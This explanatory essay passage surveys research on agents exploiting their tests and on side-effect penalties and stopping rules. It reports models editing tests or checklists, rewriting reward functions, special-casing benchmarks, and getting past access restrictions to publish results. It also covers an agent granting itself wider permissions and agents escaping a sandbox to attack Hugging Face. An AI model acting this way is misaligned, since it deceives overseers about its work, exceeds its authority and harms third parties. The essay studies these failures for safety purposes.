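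DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. Both started from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on copying good answers. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning. Ability alone doesn't explain such gaps, since Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of their tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits and o3 exploited in 11.8% of cases. Later training can evidently suppress exploits as well as encourage them.

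But even with fixed weights, the exploit rate depended on the task. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited more often on these versions. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero exploited 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks, but less than six times as often on the harder ones. The increase for Opus is too small to be strong evidence alone, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. An exploit rate measured on easy trial tasks could therefore be far lower than a frozen agent's rate on the work it does after release.

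### Exploits that arise with fixed weights

In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that exploits can develop within a single conversation. The models are now old, but the experiments are still useful because the weights could not have changed.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 revise college application essays while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. Human readers scored the same essays by the same criteria. Over five revisions, the model's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the last revision. On most criteria, the human readers saw no further improvement after the first revision, so stopping there would have lost little.

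A third copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the conversation, gave scores close to those of the human readers, so the judge had not simply overrated the essays from the beginning. The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Their shared history had apparently led them to make the same mistakes. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. The exploit Pan and colleagues found depended on the length and layout of the conversation, and a developer could remove most of it by starting the judge afresh each time.

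The other experiment casts doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a research task with a checklist they could not complete honestly. A model could score well only by editing the checklist file to make the work look done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers let it see its low score, think about how to do better and try again in the same conversation, it cheated in 2% of these conversations.

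Zero cheats in 10,000 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a cheating rate below 0.03%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would find the exploit at most 0.3% of the time, so reflecting on failure had made each later attempt more likely to cheat than the first. Other models were much more affected, with cheating rates as high as 97%. Each conversation ended at the first attempt that scored above the threshold, but this stop-on-success rule gave no protection because only a cheat could score that high.

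McKee-Reid and colleagues also put exploits found this way back into training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at a series of increasingly serious cheats, then tested it on a final task in which it could rewrite its reward function. The model occasionally did so in two of three runs when the training data came from reflective conversations, but never when the data came from single attempts. The numbers were tiny and nearly all the training examples were cheats by design, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary training. The experiment does show how search could find an exploit that training would otherwise miss, and how a training update could then preserve it.

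### A longer search against the same tests

More recent models produce exploits when they search for better programs. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) reports on searches by Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In each round, a frozen model proposed a revision. The search software measured the revision's speed on a few known configurations and kept it if it beat the best so far. After 10 to 15 rounds, the software tested the best kernel on a configuration that the search had not used.

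Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the starting program, 16 did not keep that gain on the new configuration. Gallego examined each failure and attributed two to hardware already running near its limit. In the other 14, about a quarter of all winners, the program suited only the conditions the search had measured. Nine treated the measured configurations as special cases, two gave wrong results on other configurations, and three used a method that fitted only the measured data or sizes.

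One task involved a calculation with an adjustable setting, d, which equalled 2 in every measured case. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast route for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its reasoning. The final program ran about eight times as fast as the original when d was 2, and 10% slower when d was 3. The instructions required code that worked for any value, and the program gave correct answers for both, so a correctness test would not have revealed the problem. If the search had stopped after three rounds, the program would not have contained that route, but it might have been slower in every case.

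The weights never changed, and nobody had asked the models to cheat. The search improved the measured score by repeatedly choosing whatever did best on a small set of tests. Gallego gives a bound on how misleading such a score can become. If the tests return k bits of information in total, then with probability 1 − β no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N),

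where N is the number of test configurations, drawn at random, and B is the range of possible scores. Suppose each round reveals only whether the new program beat the old one, which is one bit. To keep the error within a tenth of the range with 95% confidence, a search of ten rounds needs about 530 configurations, and a search of 100 rounds needs about 3,650. The searches used about three, and they returned detailed measurements instead of single bits.

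This bound holds for any method of proposing programs, so freezing the weights does not improve it. A developer can improve it by ending the search sooner or adding more tests. However, the bound describes the worst case, and most of Gallego's winners did carry over.

Training may still have contributed to the models' habit of tuning code to a benchmark. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had all been trained extensively before these searches began, and Gallego did not compare them with earlier versions of themselves. Gallego also used only one type of chip and ran each search once, except for three that were repeated. One repeat produced the same kind of exploit by a different route, and in another the original gain did not recur.

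### When no honest solution exists

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied coding agents that could pass their tests only by cheating. They took problems from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. One version had a test with a wrong expected value, and the other had two tests that required different results for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

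GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These were 2025 models, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

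Run-time conditions greatly changed how often models cheated, even though their weights stayed frozen. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one. Hiding the tests on the SWE-bench tasks nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them and mostly preserved honest performance, though the agents could still write code that treated the tests as a special case.

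More attempts, by contrast, made little difference. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, with feedback after each failure, the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. An agent with an independent 33% chance of cheating on each of ten submissions would have cheated in 98% of tasks. Differences between models would lower that figure, but probably not close to 38%. A model seems to cheat early on a given task or not at all.

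The independence assumption can therefore make the estimated risk too low or too high. If an agent learns from its failures, as GPT-4o-mini did with the checklist, the risk grows faster than calculated. If the agent settles on honest or dishonest behaviour at the outset, extra attempts add little risk. A developer would have to measure what share of agents that have failed honestly k times cheat on the next attempt. If that share stays constant as k increases, the simple formula is a fair approximation.

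Agents here cheated more on the impossible versions of easy problems than of hard ones, which seems to conflict with Thaman's results. But Thaman made the honest solution harder without changing the shortcut. In a complicated SWE-bench project, an agent may have to understand a lot of code even to cheat, so the harder problems may have made both the honest solution and the shortcut harder.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that judged a task to be faulty end the run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little.

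Unlike a give-up rule, this exit requires the agent to recognise that it should stop, and not every model does. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split when they offered a way out in the three of their settings that had an impossible task. Exploit rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed level or rose slightly for the others. The way out worked best in data entry, where the models only had to skip the missing task. There, Grok's rate fell to 7% and every other model's to below 3%.

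A change in the surrounding program can thus remove most of an agent's exploits without altering its weights, which supports the view that exploits come from conditions at run time. But the weights determine whether the agent uses the exit. A fixed limit on attempts doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, though it would have done little to stop agents that cheat on their first submission.

### When training and search combine

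The earlier formula for accepting the first answer that passes, p / (p + s), shows how training and run-time search interact. Suppose training has raised the exploit's probability to 0.3 per attempt, while an honest fix has a probability of 0.2. The accepted answer is then an exploit 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time, even though the agent searches very little, needing only two attempts on average.

The table gives the share of tasks that end in an exploit, with honest success kept at 0.2. As before, it assumes independent attempts and a proxy reward that ranks the exploit above an honest fix.

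| Exploit probability per attempt | One attempt | First passing answer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | Nearly 100% |

Stopping at the first passing answer greatly reduces exploits while they are rare, but it helps much less once training has made them common. Even with a limit of one attempt, 30% of tasks end in an exploit, and exploits make up 60% of the answers that pass. The developer then has to retrain the agent, go back to earlier weights or close the loophole.

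On impossible tasks, the rate of cheating also depends on both training and the limit on search. If an agent gives up after ten attempts and has a 0.00001 probability of using an exploit on each attempt, it cheats on about one in 10,000 impossible tasks. If that probability is 0.3, it cheats on 97% of them. The give-up rule therefore works well only if training has kept the exploit rare. A developer who freezes a well-behaved policy still needs a stopping rule within each task, particularly when some tasks have no honest solution, because an unlimited search can eventually reach even a rare exploit.

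Closing the loophole helps whether exploits come from training or from search at run time. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files, made the grader stricter and checked intermediate steps, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the number of tasks completed. Thaman expects such defences to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits, and the many new exploits that emerged late in the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next suggest the same.

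### An experiment that would separate the two

No study described here varied both training and run-time search in the same model. The Qwen 3 4B experiment varied the training, including whether the loophole was open, but did not test longer searches. Zhong and colleagues varied the number of submissions and whether models could opt out of the task, but they used already trained models whose training differed and was mostly undisclosed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied both reasoning training and reasoning effort, but in different sets of models.

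A better experiment would start with several copies of one model. The researchers would leave some copies without reinforcement learning, train others on tasks with every known loophole closed, and train the rest on the same tasks with one loophole open. They would repeat each kind of training several times, because exploits can become common in one run and not another. They would then freeze every copy and give it the same new tasks, some solvable and some impossible, with 1, 10 or 100 attempts. The agent would see its earlier failures in half the trials and start afresh on each attempt in the other half. Hidden tests would separate honest answers from exploits.

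If rewarded exploits are the main source of cheating, the copies trained with the loopholes open should cheat far more than the others on their very first attempt. If reasoning training makes models more likely to cheat even when it never rewards cheating, the copies trained with the loopholes closed should also cheat more than the untrained ones. If run-time search is the main source, all three groups should cheat rarely at first and more often as the number of attempts grows, and the increase should be steeper when they can see their earlier failures. The new tasks would need to include loopholes that no copy had met in training, to show whether learned cheating carries over to them.

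Such an experiment would need about 300,000 independent attempts, none of them showing the exploit, to establish with 95% confidence that the exploit's probability is below 0.00001. That is affordable with a small model and short programming problems. But a single run of a frontier agent on Thaman's tasks cost between $5 and $50, so the same test would cost at least $1.5 million.

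## Whether stopping sooner reduces side effects

The proxy reward does not count side effects, so a coding agent that deletes a colleague's file while making a correct fix can score as well as one that leaves the file alone. A rule that stops the agent at a certain score therefore influences side effects only indirectly, and judging whether it reduces them requires a measure of side effects that does not depend on the score.

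### Measuring what an agent disturbs

Designers could list everything an agent must leave alone, but they would be bound to forget something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a general penalty instead. Their agent maximises

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The baseline s′_{t+1} is a state to compare it with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase because breaking it would save only a little time, but it still breaks eggs when someone wants an omelette.

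One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then every irreversible action carries the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over all possible states s:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In its simplest form, R is the highest probability the agent can have of ever getting from x to y.

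A three-by-three room with a box in the middle is small enough to work out by hand. The agent can push the box but not pull it, and it has to move the box because its task is to reach the middle square. The box can be on any of the nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states, all reachable at the start. One push puts the box against a wall. After that, the agent can never return it to the middle and can only slide it along the wall into a corner, where it stays permanently.

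| Final position of the box | Reachable states | Penalty if only a return to the baseline counts | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 24 | 1 | 0.67 |
| In a corner | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

An agent that stops at the middle square has pushed the box once. It incurs a smaller relative reachability penalty than an agent that keeps tidying and pushes the box into a corner, because pushing it there makes more of the room's states unreachable.

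Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise this idea from reaching states to achieving goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise an action a by

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where Q_i is the best score the agent could still achieve on goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary goals in the room are to have the box in the middle, halfway along the right wall, or in the bottom right corner. Compared with an untouched room, a push to the right wall rules out one of the three goals, and a further push into the corner rules out two.

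The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger game with randomly generated levels, using a single auxiliary goal. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP that the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do another, since a destroyed robot can do neither. The penalty also applies to gains in ability. Otherwise an agent could avoid being shut down and become more capable than it would have been, without being penalized for being harder to correct.

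Neither measure makes an agent stop searching. The agent still maximises its reward, but that reward includes the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps this design and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

Nobody can list every possible state of a company's email and files, so tests of language-model agents use a cruder measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies which changes the user has authorised in each of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and counts any other change as collateral damage. This shows whether the agent stayed within its permissions but doesn't measure how much harm it did.

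### Why stopping early might help

An agent that stops early takes fewer actions. If each action on a live system has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something, a run of 20 actions breaks something 2% of the time and a run of 200 actions 18% of the time.

Stopping sooner directly reduces side effects only when the search itself changes the world. An agent that drafts 100 fixes in scratch copies of the code and installs one changes the real files once, as does an agent that drafts and installs a single fix. Ending the first agent's search early saves computing time, but it reduces side effects only if the agent would otherwise have installed a more damaging fix.

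Stopping sooner might well reduce side effects, because a maximiser accepts any amount of uncounted damage for a slightly higher score. Suppose a coding agent could make a program 30% faster by tidying its code, or 31% faster by also switching off the company's error logs. A maximiser would switch off the logs, but an agent that needs only a 25% improvement has no reason to prefer that plan. In the AXRP interview, Turner went further, saying he thought a very capable AI that maximises would choose a catastrophic outcome under all but a few of the objectives a designer might write down.

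### Ten acceptable plans

An agent that needs a 25% improvement also has no reason to avoid switching off the logs, since it can clear its threshold with the logs on or off. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in 2015 with an agent that can meet its goal by pressing a button to make one paperclip. The agent might only press the button, or it might first turn itself into a maximiser or send out a helper to remake the universe. All of these plans meet the goal, so designers who want the least disruptive one have to specify that separately.

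Suppose ten plans meet the threshold and three of them cause damage. An agent that picks among the ten at random will cause damage 30% of the time, even if its designers set a modest threshold to limit what it does. Whether a maximiser would cause damage more or less often depends on how the damaging plans score.

| Scores of the three damaging plans | Maximiser does damage | Random choice does damage |
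|---|---|---|
| Highest of the ten | Always | 30% |
| Unrelated to damage | 30% on average | 30% |
| Lowest of the ten | Never | 30% |

The argument about extreme plans assumes the case in the first row. The case in the last row is also plausible, because a careless plan may barely pass the tests while a thorough one passes easily and leaves everything in order.

Real agents, which do not choose at random, still cause side effects while meeting their goals. Across 11 language models in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal also made an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, and any change it made before asking counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

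The models differed much more in collateral damage than in success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, so a threshold on task success would hardly distinguish them. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on coding tasks. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 37% both correctly and without causing the harm the researchers tested for. The researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused the harm, so these figures don't estimate everyday behaviour.

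In one example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same content again if it runs twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file. That is also one of the shortest solutions, so penalizing effort would not have prevented it. An effort penalty makes the agent choose the acceptable plan that takes it the least effort, but that plan may cause the user a lot of trouble.

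A more direct remedy is to choose among the acceptable plans by how little they disturb the environment, as the aspiration-based agents of Heitzig and colleagues could do. If a check recognises two of the three damaging plans, eight plans remain, one of them damaging, so a random choice does damage one time in eight. But if the first acceptable plan the agent finds fails the check, it has to keep looking, so reducing side effects can take more search within a task.

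### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping early can also leave a change half made. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go from a house to a store. It opens the door to leave, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. Closing the door brings the agent no nearer to the store, so an agent that does only what the task needs will leave the door open.

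A side-effect penalty may not correct this, depending on its baseline. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, where the vase is still whole. But with that baseline, an agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

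Work on software has the same structure as the toy door case. Suppose a coding agent has to rename a database column in 40 places and gives up after 25. The program worked before the change and would have worked after all 40 edits, but it fails with only 25. A give-up rule is more likely to cause this than a stop-on-success rule, because it ends the work when the effort runs out, whatever state the files are in. A stop-on-success rule leaves code that passes its tests, though it may also leave temporary files and running processes.

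Developers can avoid most incomplete changes by having the agent work on a copy and transfer the result only when it is complete. If the agent gives up, they discard the copy. This doesn't help with actions that affect systems outside the copy. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine in tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

It is safest for an agent to quit before it takes its first risky action. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, used simulated tools to test 12 models on 144 risky tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. Telling the agents to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely telling them they were free to quit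 raised safety by 0.17.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter instructions, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Its helpfulness stayed at about 1.0, which suggests that it mostly quit tasks it would have handled badly. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. A language model assigned all the scores, and the agents relied on their own judgement of risk, so these results are only indirect evidence about a fixed limit on effort.

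### When the agent never reaches the threshold

If the agent cannot reach its threshold, a stop-on-success rule never takes effect, and the agent keeps acting until something else stops it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its permitted environment.

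In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its results. Earlier models had found no way past the restrictions and gave up on posting. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not take the information back, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the submission, so the contest may have benefited.

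The earlier calculation, with a 0.1% risk per action, may understate the danger of long runs. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, so the risk per action may rise too. Training the models to remember instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it for a limited group and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, several of the model's commands had hung, and the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before taking effect.

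### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) lists three conditions that occurred together: impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assigned goals.

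The agents rarely gave up on a task. They were more likely to join an unauthorised message board, and the attack that grew out of it, when their task was harder and they had used more reasoning. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the unsolved tasks as the hardest 22%. OpenAI's report defines them more specifically, as tasks that no model answered correctly. They made up 93% of the tasks discussed, measured by number of tasks, not by messages or the time agents spent on them. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

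Some unsolved tasks may be solvable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the test's creators consider 30–40% of the target programs impossible to exploit in the intended way. That estimate can exceed 22% because an agent might sometimes get a correct answer in another way.

Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many continued even though they were already confident that their task was impossible.

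A stop-on-success rule could not have helped with those tasks, since agents could succeed only by cheating. If anything, such a rule gives the agent a reason to cheat, because only a passing score ends the work. A give-up rule might have helped, since in the tests on impossible tasks described earlier, letting agents ask for human help instead of finishing greatly reduced cheating by some models.

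To see where a limit might go, suppose that the 22% are impossible and that an agent has an even chance of solving any other task in each ten hours of work. A task still unsolved after ten hours then has a 36% chance of being impossible, rising to 53% after 20 hours and 82% after 40. Each further hour is therefore less likely to produce an honest solution, while the agent has the same opportunity to do harm. OpenAI had a reason to allow long runs, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a strict limit would have hidden some of that ability.

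The incident also gives some direct evidence about the effect of ending runs. By the morning of July 12, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell significantly. They attribute the fall partly to the runs ending and partly to the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the scorer.

Two details suggest that a limit on each agent would not be enough. An agent's findings stayed on the board after its run ended, so others could continue its search. Some agents also persuaded others with little of their effort budget left to run experiments that might ruin the persuaded agents' own tasks. An agent near its limit has less to lose by taking risks. A give-up rule would therefore have to cover shared notes as well as individual runs, and it would work better if it ended a run before the agent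 could use its last few hours.

In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that its models run with in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary, but such a large reduction suggests that clear boundaries can sometimes reduce side effects more than a shorter run does.

### Frozen habits and changing users

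If the agent's tasks and surroundings stay the same, freezing its policy keeps the rate of harmful actions constant, but the damage still accumulates. An agent that deletes the wrong file in one out of every 1,000 tasks will delete about 100 wrong files over 100,000 tasks.

The habit may already be common when the developer freezes the policy. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding systems increased during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent gave itself wider permissions, changed the time and earned the reward. Freezing the policy earlier in that run would probably have kept such behaviour less common, but the model would also have lacked whatever useful skills it learned later.

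An agent that keeps learning after release could unlearn damaging habits, but only if users notice the damage. Chen and colleagues point out that a correct result may reassure users. If an agent merges two files into the first and leaves the second empty, the user may be satisfied with the merged file and overlook the empty one. Training on that reaction would make the agent more likely to empty files.

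Continual learning adds another kind of side effect, because the agent can change the people whose reactions train it. Recommender systems are the standard example. Suppose viewers of a video service want 20% of their videos to be sensational. The system shows them 25%, because such videos get slightly more clicks, and each week the share viewers want moves a tenth of the way towards the share they are shown.

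If the developer freezes the system at 25%, viewers' tastes approach 25% and stay there. If the system learns every week and always shows five points more than viewers currently want, their tastes rise by half a point a week, reaching 46% after a year. Nobody asked the system to change viewers' tastes, and the problem can't be detected from the number of clicks.

Comparing each week with the one before would show a change of only half a point, but comparing with the original audience would show the full 26-point rise, as with small losses over many releases. Retraining once a year instead would slow the rise to about five points a year but not stop it.

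## How each kind of stopping copes with unfamiliar situations

A frozen policy can succeed in a situation it never met in training if it uses what it observes during the task, but ordinary training often doesn't reward this. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that feeds otters. The robot trains in a few zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in a new zoo, although it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

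The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one. This uncertainty has the same effect as hiding the enclosure from the robot.

Researchers call an environment with hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues define an "epistemic POMDP", in which the hidden information is the identity of the environment itself. Let D be everything the agent observed in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that the true environment is M. Each task begins with a random draw of one environment from this distribution, and the agent acts in it without seeing which one it is. The expected reward of a policy π is then

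J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is its expected reward in environment M. If the agent's initial beliefs match the way environments really arise, J(π) is also the reward to expect from π in a new environment after training. In general, the policy that maximises it has to take account of what has happened so far in the task, because early observations help to reveal which environment this is.

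A policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment can still be a bad choice. Suppose that each press of a switch earns 1 point in 99% of the environments that fit the agent's training and loses 199 points in the rest, while leaving it alone earns nothing. Always pressing the switch is optimal with 99% probability, but it loses 1 point per step on average. Pressing it at random half the time loses half a point per step on average. If the agent instead presses the switch until it loses points and then stops for good, it gains an average of 0.99n − 1.99 points over n steps, which is positive for any task of three steps or more.

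### Three tries at an answer

Suppose an agent has three tries at a question and believes that the answer is A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After each wrong try, it learns only that the try was wrong. If it repeats A, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it guesses at random each time, with probabilities 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, it succeeds with probability

0.6(1 − 0.5³) + 0.3(1 − 0.65³) + 0.1(1 − 0.85³) ≈ 0.78.

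If it tries A, then B, then C, it always succeeds.

All three policies can have frozen weights. "Try the most likely answer you have not yet ruled out" is a fixed rule that an agent can follow without updating its weights. The agent that repeats A fails because it ignores what it learns during the task.

Guessing randomly partly makes up for having no memory. An agent that cannot remember its earlier tries does best by guessing A 59% of the time, B 41% of the time, and never C. This strategy succeeds about 80% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with unlimited tries, the agent should guess each answer in proportion to the square root of its probability. It then makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.5 for the agent that eliminates answers.

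Ghosh and colleagues also ran a version of this game with pictures of clothing. They trained a network on 10,000 images, giving it up to 20 guesses to label each one correctly. On a new image, the network either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. Two variants did as well as this network in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other ruled out each label that proved wrong.

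Making the policy more cautious doesn't solve this problem. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, describe a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and a picture that indicates which one. A cautious agent that misreads the picture will keep pushing the same locked door. In another example, an agent crossing a city has plenty of data on the main roads but little on a promising side street. A cautious agent stays on the main roads, whereas an adaptive one can try the side street and turn back if the way is blocked.

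Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, the side street takes 15, and finding the side street blocked and returning to the main road takes 5 minutes. Trying the side street saves time on average if it is open more than a quarter of the time, but for an agent that can't turn back, it would have to be open much more often.

### Robots with frozen weights

Robots often face changes that their cameras cannot show, such as a worn joint or a mug that is full rather than empty. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five frozen robot policies in simulation under eleven hidden physical changes, including delayed commands, weakened joints and an arm that moves only half as far as instructed. The policies alone completed an average of 27.8% of tasks. With RoboAda, a program that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the robot, they completed 62.9%.

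RoboAda assumes that the policy's plan is still right and only the commands are wrong. The policy issues commands in short batches. After each batch, RoboAda works out which commands would have produced the observed motion on the original robot. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, the answer is half the commands actually sent. RoboAda then weighs three hypotheses for each direction of movement:

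- Nothing has changed.
- The robot scales or shifts every command.
- The error depends on the robot's state, as when a load appears once it grasps something.

A hypothesis gains weight only when it predicts motion it has not yet been fitted to. RoboAda chooses the next commands to minimise the expected error across all three. When the arm responded at 30%, 50% or 70% of its normal strength, the estimate reached the true value within four to six batches.

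The first hypothesis guards against adapting to noise. In one set of tests with random disturbances that had no consistent direction, a frozen policy succeeded 58.9% of the time. Correcting only by scaling and shifting lowered the success rate to 50.9%, because it treated the noise as a real change. Weighing all three hypotheses gave a success rate of 62.8%.

Zhang and colleagues compared RoboAda with seven other methods on one of the policies. Six of the seven make gradient updates to an added model during the task, while the policy's weights stay frozen. The table shows success rates for the strongest and weakest of the seven, with no hidden change and with seven of the hidden changes.

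| Method | Hidden change | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer (weakest) | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| GrBAL (strongest) | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

The TTT layer halved the success rate of a robot with no faults, which shows that adapting can be worse than doing nothing. The figures may understate what the seven methods can do elsewhere, because Zhang and colleagues had to re-implement all of them for a kind of policy the methods weren't designed for.

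RoboAda does not explore. It learns from movements the robot would have made anyway, and it sends the first batch of commands uncorrected. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies problems a robot can solve only by trying something, such as opening a closed door that might need a push or a pull, on the left or the right.

The robot SCOUT has a policy and a second network that predicts the outcome of each action. Both take in the same short list of numbers, which represents the robot's belief about the object. When an outcome differs from the prediction, SCOUT adjusts these numbers to reduce the error, without changing any network weights. Its training included failed attempts, so that it learned to use such errors to choose better actions.

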